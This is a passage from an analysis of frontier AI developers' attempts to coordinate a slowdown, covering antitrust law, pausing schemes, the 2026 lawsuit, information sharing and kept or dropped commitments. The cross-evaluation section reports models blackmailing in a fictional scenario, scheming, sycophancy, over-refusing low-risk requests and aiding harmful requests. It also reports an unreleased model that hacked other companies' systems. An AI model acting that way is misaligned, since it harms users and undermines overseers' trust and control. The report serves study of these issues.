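The evidence comes from the three people who ran the games, all of whom helped design them and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and discussed their experiences with each other over the years. Their account helps identify ways an agreement could fail, such as secret research or a change of government, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any of them is.

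### What experts expect from a race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It involved 272 experts and three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the 24 risks it covered was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one.

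On average, the experts surveyed gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk in the study.

These ratings don't show that the experts had confidence in cooperation. The study described pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary pact and another a strict law. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures were feasible or would work. They argue that the collective action problem makes voluntary action by developers insufficient, but the ratings don't test whether companies could overcome that problem.

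The estimates of harm may also be too high. The experts volunteered for the study, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Only 9 of the 227 experts who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, so the study is weak evidence of what developers themselves would accept.

The employees who signed the 2026 petition are closer to those decisions, but the petition includes only people who agree with it. A survey of willingness to slow down would also have to include colleagues who didn't sign, and ask separately about slowing down alone, with American rivals, and with both American rivals and Chinese companies.

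## What competition law lets AI developers agree on

AI developers may break competition law (antitrust law in the United States) simply by agreeing to slow down together. The law restricts agreements between rivals because rivals often use them to raise prices or offer less. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies the American rules to AI developers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants the law to allow more cooperation on safety, so his warnings about legal risk also support his case for reform.

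### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it has to show that companies agreed on something and that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade.

The agreement doesn't have to be written or enforceable. The Justice Department's manual on criminal cases, which Felstead quotes, counts any "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors. The offence is complete once they agree, even if nobody acts on the plan. So two developers that privately agree to make matching promises have an agreement under Section 1, even though neither could sue the other for breaking it.

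Companies may act alike without agreeing to do so. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court ruled against the consumers because they had mainly described similar behaviour that each company might have chosen on its own.

Competition law allows some of the cooperation that game theorists describe. A developer may slow down when it sees a rival slow down, and speed up again if the rival does, as long as each decides for itself. But developers would struggle to settle on a starting date, a limit and a method of inspection without discussing them.

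The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases over an illegal agreement, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue too, as can customers and other businesses, who bring most antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

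### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel's output limit

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, without hearing any justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

An output restriction is an agreement to produce, develop or sell less. If oil companies agree to pump less, their customers pay more for each barrel, whereas an agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly may leave customers paying the same price for a worse model than they would otherwise have had. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as, at least in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that agreed with this description could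 hold the pause illegal per se.

Two Supreme Court cases show how much room a court would have to do otherwise. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Court considered a limit that the main association for American college sports had placed on its members' televised football games. The Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because colleges can't play football against each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the association.

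This exception fits AI badly, because developers can build models without agreeing on anything. Felstead takes another argument from the same case, that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. Developers would have a better chance with this argument, because no court has much experience with agreements to pause AI training.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not let developers defend a pause on safety grounds. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for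 the public, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. The second reason seems weak, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The risk of catastrophe is a stronger reason, but a court would have to accept that the danger is real, and experts disagree about that.

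### A pause that begins when a model fails a test

The legal risk depends on how developers design a pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed one that starts only when a test reveals a dangerous capability, unlike a general moratorium. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or develop biological weapons.
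2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer, possibly with the help of an outside auditor.
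5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But that question concerned only the company that detects them, while the scheme also stops its rivals, whose models may not have failed any evaluations. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a capability must be to start a pause, or which models count as similar, which determines how many rivals must pause. A developer that is behind might exploit these gaps to trigger a pause and catch up.

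Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who decides when work resumes | What keeps developers to it | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together | Contractual penalties | High, because a court may condemn the agreement per se |
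| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor's access to the models, under a separate contract with each developer | In between, with a plausible case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigations and fines | None for obeying the law |

Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with one another and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. A developer that breaks the contract pays a penalty, but it might decide that continuing its work is worth the penalty. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign.

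They are more hopeful about a shared auditor, which they consider close to the best balance between social benefit and feasibility. In separate contracts, each developer would agree to let the auditor test its models and to pause whenever any participant's model failed. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little to judgement. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output, so the separate contracts could work much like a single agreement.

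Alaga and Schuett also suggest that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, could make pausing a condition of membership. They imagine this would avoid antitrust trouble, but add that they aren't antitrust experts. They seem too optimistic, because the ban on price competition in the engineers' case was also an association's rule for its members, and it was still illegal.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. Suppose developers exchange notices whenever a model fails and let inspectors confirm that training has stopped. Detecting defection faster makes cooperation more stable, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the notices to show what the companies had agreed and the inspection reports to show that they had carried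 it out.

A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but it would give each developer less reason to trust the others. The law therefore pushes developers towards voluntary pausing, the version Alaga and Schuett like least.

OpenAI has promised to do something that could violate competition law. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that one of them stops competing. The charter doesn't define precisely when the promise applies, so OpenAI may never have to act on it.

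### Sharing information, testing together and setting standards

Most other cooperation on safety carries less legal risk, because it doesn't require anyone to produce less. If two developers test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, both can still release whatever they like. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers could point to better tests and safer products as benefits.

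Congress has already encouraged this kind of work through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. The act also applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a joint pause.

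Competition law also applies to the information developers share with each other. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes. A developer that warns its rivals about a new way of stealing model weights has a good claim to this exemption. It is less clear whether the act covers research on a model that deceives its users, so Felstead recommends a separate exemption for information about AI risks.

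An article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, argues that large technology companies risk violating Section 1 if they form an alliance to share sensitive information and best practices, even to protect vital internet systems. Whether that is right depends on what the companies share, because details of an attack help everyone defend themselves, whereas knowing each other's prices, release dates and training schedules helps competitors avoid competing.

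This distinction complicates verifying a pause, because a developer can't check that a rival has stopped training without learning about the rival's training runs, which is the kind of information a cartel would want. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by inspecting each company's records and telling the others only whether it had kept its promise. The companies would learn less about each other's plans, but they would still have an agreement to slow down.

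A safety motive also doesn't excuse agreements about price. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price. Even if they spent all the extra money on safety research, a court could condemn the agreement per se.

European law has similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Developers who paused together would have to persuade European authorities that making AI safer counts as progress, even when it delays new products.

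Joint research faces fewer legal obstacles in Europe. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, describes joint research as most likely to promote progress if the parties bring complementary skills, assets or activities. The EU's AI Act also makes developers act alike without any agreement between them, by requiring them to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and to mitigate those risks.

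### Proposals for a safe harbour

Felstead proposes a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Congress would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk. The amendment could apply only after specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and would require a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. This would fit Alaga and Schuett's scheme better than a general slowdown, which no single test failure would trigger.

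The government could also act without Congress. From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines for collaborations among competitors, with "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

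Developers with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it thinks antitrust law applies to the plan. This could help with joint testing, for example. But even after a favorable review, state attorneys general could still sue, because they don't have to follow the federal government's enforcement choices, and subscribers could bring their own cases. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from all these suits.

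Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages even cooperation that would survive in court, because companies fear years of litigation. This is plausible but hard to measure from outside, because a company that doesn't want to cooperate can blame antitrust law whatever its real reason. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their 2025 joint evaluation, and suggests that fear of scrutiny may explain why, though the companies may equally have wanted to protect trade secrets.

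### The lawsuit over the 2026 slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI developers slow down together, and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated their discussions or at least enabled them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

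On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that slower progress makes those subscriptions less valuable.

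The plaintiffs base their complaint on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on Amodei's request for a waiver. They argue that it shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. This inference seems weak. A careful company may ask for legal cover because the law is unclear, and the Justice Department's business reviews exist partly for companies that want to ask before they act. Lehane's statement looks more damaging, because it suggests that the companies were working together before they announced their support for a slowdown. But they may have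 been working together on something else, and the plaintiffs still have to show that they agreed to slow down.

The September promises were vague, which may help the companies here by making it harder to prove a deal with definite terms. The plaintiffs would also have difficulty calculating damages, because they would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

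In its first reported defence, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies' case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Koenig (2026), a reporter for the legal news service Law360, wrote that the plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to leave the joint case. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

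Besides the lawsuit accusing them of agreeing to slow down, developers face one that seeks to block their development of AI models. A coalition of nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks.

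### The cartel objection

The objection in the subscribers' case also applies to other agreements to slow down. Companies that make them may be protecting themselves as well as the public. Each could spend less on chips and researchers without falling behind its rivals, and the current leaders could keep their lead for longer. The companies would also be deciding for themselves how much competition is safe. The plaintiffs argue, in much the same terms as the Supreme Court in the engineers' case, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

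The objection applies even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere. According to Stan, the plaintiffs don't claim that the concerns are fake. An executive can fear a catastrophe and still choose the limits that cost the company least. Felstead, who supports cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption for AI developers because power in the industry is already concentrated.

But the objection applies to private agreements, and developers can slow down in other ways. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect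 joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. However, a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead.

A government-organised slowdown would answer more of the objection, because officials don't profit from the limits they set. But their approval doesn't by itself make an agreement legal. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The same reasoning could apply to the White House accord, which is voluntary. Its signatories can probably discuss testing methods at their regular meetings without much legal risk, but agreeing on release dates there would be far riskier.

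A statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind developers that never wanted to cooperate. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

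## How developers have shared, tested and kept their promises since 2023

Competition law restricts developers least when they exchange warnings and test each other's models, and neither activity requires anyone to slow down. Developers have done some of both. They have also made promises that could delay a product or lose them a lead, and they have kept these less well.

### The Frontier Model Forum

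Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Its executive director listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, so a promise among members doesn't cover several companies that could overtake them.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information about risks from frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

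| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and ways of corrupting its training data |
| Threats to models | Likely attackers, their methods and signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Helping someone develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously |

Companies lose little by sharing the first two kinds. Someone who finds a jailbreak for one model will probably try it on others, so each member gains from its rivals' warnings. The third kind is more sensitive because a developer that warns its rivals about a new model's abilities also tells them how far ahead it is. In some theoretical models of an AI race, knowing this tempts rivals to hurry.

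The Forum had passed on some warnings before the agreement existed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have harmless or dangerous purposes.

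Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most specific outside account. People familiar with the matter said the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", a commercial threat in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers without permission. A longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that American officials think the practice costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

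This case shows that close rivals can share information about an ongoing problem. It doesn't show that they would do so against their own interests, because all three lose customers when someone copies their models. Askell and colleagues would call this a shared downside. The companies also have a safety reason to cooperate, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the commercial reason would have been enough.

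The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that they couldn't find out whether or how anyone enforces it. The Forum's updates leave out the number of warnings, how quickly members sent them and which companies contributed most, and they mention no failures. If a member kept quiet about a dangerous capability, the public would have no way of knowing, and the other members might not find out until the model was on sale. That delay would make defection hard to deter in the repeated game.

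In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to "enable and incentivize responsible information sharing", including voluntary briefings for governments. The Forum also announced in its February update that it plans to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate body to set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

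### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. The companies tested whether the models were misaligned, meaning that they tended to act against the intentions of the people they were supposed to serve, and whether the models would help with harmful requests.

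*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already public, and both teams used them through an API, the interface that software developers pay to use. Each company switched off some of the safety filters it normally runs around its models, because they would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic couldn't run tests that require reading a model's private reasoning.

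Anthropic used a version of Claude to play users and invent situations in which a model might misbehave. Its main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model assigned the scores, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI mostly ran tests it already used on its own models, such as trying to trick a model into revealing a password.

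Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but every model did something worrying in at least some artificial settings. When the tester's instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs, and in most cases the user only had to ask. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. All the models except o3 tended to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a problem known as sycophancy, and sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

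| Test | Company that ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% |
| Refusing requests that carried little risk | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made up more answers |

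OpenAI also found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In its tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

These numbers can't show which company's models are safer, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, which partly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. OpenAI's tests could favor Claude. For example, one replayed attacks that OpenAI's testers had developed against particular OpenAI models, and these might miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

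The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots. OpenAI could compare its models with Claude on its own tests, and Anthropic tested for things OpenAI hadn't concentrated on, such as whether a model would alert journalists to wrongdoing by its operator. Anthropic also learned where its tools failed. But OpenAI wrote that it was generally already working on the weaknesses Anthropic found, so it isn't clear that the exchange changed what either company did next.

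It also posed little risk to the companies. They shared results with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and by the time they published them, OpenAI had replaced its main model with GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. A bad result could embarrass a company, but it couldn't delay those launches. Letting a rival test an unreleased model would be a much bigger concession, because the rival would learn what was coming and might find a reason to hold it back.

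The companies may never have repeated the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because these tests take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

A year later, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two had come close to a formal arrangement. The proposed contract, which was to be legally binding, would have given each company access to the other's commercially available models and barred it from keeping the other's data. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as still under way in September. But the South Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the same report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증'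 협약 추진*, places them early in the year. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had reached a deal before July, when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment.

The contract would have made cross-testing harder to abandon, but it wouldn't have covered the model behind the July incident, which wasn't commercially available. Elon Musk suggested in September that rival laboratories should review each other's models before release. Such reviews would cover models like that one, but they would place a greater burden on the company being reviewed.

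### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

In the White House commitments of 2023, AI companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and develop AI that helps with major social problems.

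*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into specific actions and scores all 16 signatories on the actions that public information confirms. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average company scored slightly above half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

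A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero. It may have a good reason to keep quiet, because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. A low score therefore shows that the public can't check whether a company kept its promises, and is weaker evidence that the company broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

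At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how each company will recognise severe risks and what it will do about them. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

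The safety frameworks that AI companies have published score poorly against established risk management practice. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would still have scored only about 50 percent. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

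Broader ratings give a similar impression. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had independent experts grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on planning for the risk that AI escapes human control. The grades can't be read as rates of compliance with the Seoul text, because they cover much more than that text and the institute is an advocate.

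A breach is much easier to notice when the promise is specific. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the revised version in August. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, call for transparency but don't set a deadline for it after a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the commitments, Google maintained that it was honouring them, and both sides could defend their reading.

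### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some promises depend on what competitors do. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead). The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when the promise might apply.

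This promise would be extraordinarily expensive to keep. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and it can always conclude that it is ahead. OpenAI has never declared that the condition was met, so its behaviour so far doesn't show whether it would keep the promise.

OpenAI added a very different clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

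OpenAI reasons that strict rules achieve less when a rival has already made the same danger available to everyone. If a competitor's model will help anyone attack a power grid, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. This argument is reasonable for one model and one kind of harm, but it is weaker when the harms add up, for example when a second unsafe system could fail in a different way or when attackers can combine the two.

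The clause also resembles the trigger strategies of game theory, in which the threat to respond deters defection. But a rival that weakens its safeguards may not mind if OpenAI does the same, since most of the added risk falls on people outside both companies. And if several developers adopt such a clause, one careless release could allow all of them to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the offender limits how far it would weaken its own, though each further lapse by a rival would loosen that limit.

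Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause training. When the company introduced the policy in 2023, it said the rules would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Versions released in between had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger point without equivalent protection. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

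Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic's new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and safety roadmaps with goals for its own work.

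Anthropic, which had tried to act alone, was describing a collective action problem. But it also faced intense competition in 2023, and its pledge had been valuable largely because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told *TIME* that danger might now rise gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

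The new condition also reduces what a company would lose by keeping the promise, because a company with a long lead can pause for a few months and still be first, while one that is only slightly ahead may lose its position. The leading American developers are usually so close together that the condition for a pause will rarely be met. Others therefore can't rely on the promise in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

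### Which promises have become law

The promises that governments have turned into law are mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they secure unreleased model weights, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, mitigate their risks and report serious incidents.

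| Promise | How it has fared | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other developers | The Forum reports success but publishes few details | None between companies, though California and the EU require incident reports to officials |
| Test a rival's models | One published exchange, in 2025 | None |
| Protect model weights | Average score of 17% for public evidence | California requires developers to describe their protections, and the EU requires adequate security |
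| Publish a safety framework | Twelve companies had done so by late 2025, with scores of 8% to 35% | California requires large developers to publish and follow one |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic removed its pledge in 2026 | None in California, but the EU can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Help a rival that is about to reach AGI | OpenAI has never invoked the clause | None |

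SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause, provided that it explained why.

### Whether compliance falls as the cost rises

The record seems to fit the theory that companies keep promises that are easy to keep and abandon hard ones. They have shared jailbreaks and tested models that were already on sale. Most of the leading developers have published frameworks, which takes some staff time, but the frameworks lack substance. The company that had most clearly promised to stop training even if its rivals continued withdrew that promise when it expected them to do so.

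Selective reporting could produce part of this pattern. The companies and their own association are the main sources on information sharing, and they have little reason to announce that a member withheld something. But anyone can see when a company fails to publish a document it promised. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies keep 70 out of 100 easy promises and 70 out of 100 hard ones, and publicise 50 successes of each kind. If no broken easy promises come to light but 15 broken hard ones do, observers will see a compliance rate of 100 percent for the easy promises and 77 percent for the hard ones, even though companies kept both equally often.

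The bias can also work the other way. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about protecting model weights than about any other commitment. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have excellent security, and the score doesn't show which ones. This weakens the support that the theory gets from weight protection, which is expensive and has the lowest White House score.

More reports from the companies wouldn't fully solve this. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. They choose both the tests and which results to publish. The 2025 exchange was valuable partly because each company gave up that choice for a few weeks, although both still published only after seeing each other's findings.

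The changes to written policies are better evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new texts without trusting a company's account of its own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safeguards depend more on what rivals do, and Anthropic gave the downsides of stopping alone as its reason. These are only two companies, and neither admitted breaking its earlier promise. Anthropic changed its pledge before it had publicly reached the point of having to pause, so its record can't show whether it would have kept the promise.

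## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier development together

By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies that let them do less for safety if their rivals did less. Seven months later, the chief executives of both companies said the whole industry should slow down. The months that followed are the closest yet to a test of informal restraint among frontier developers, but the period is short and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

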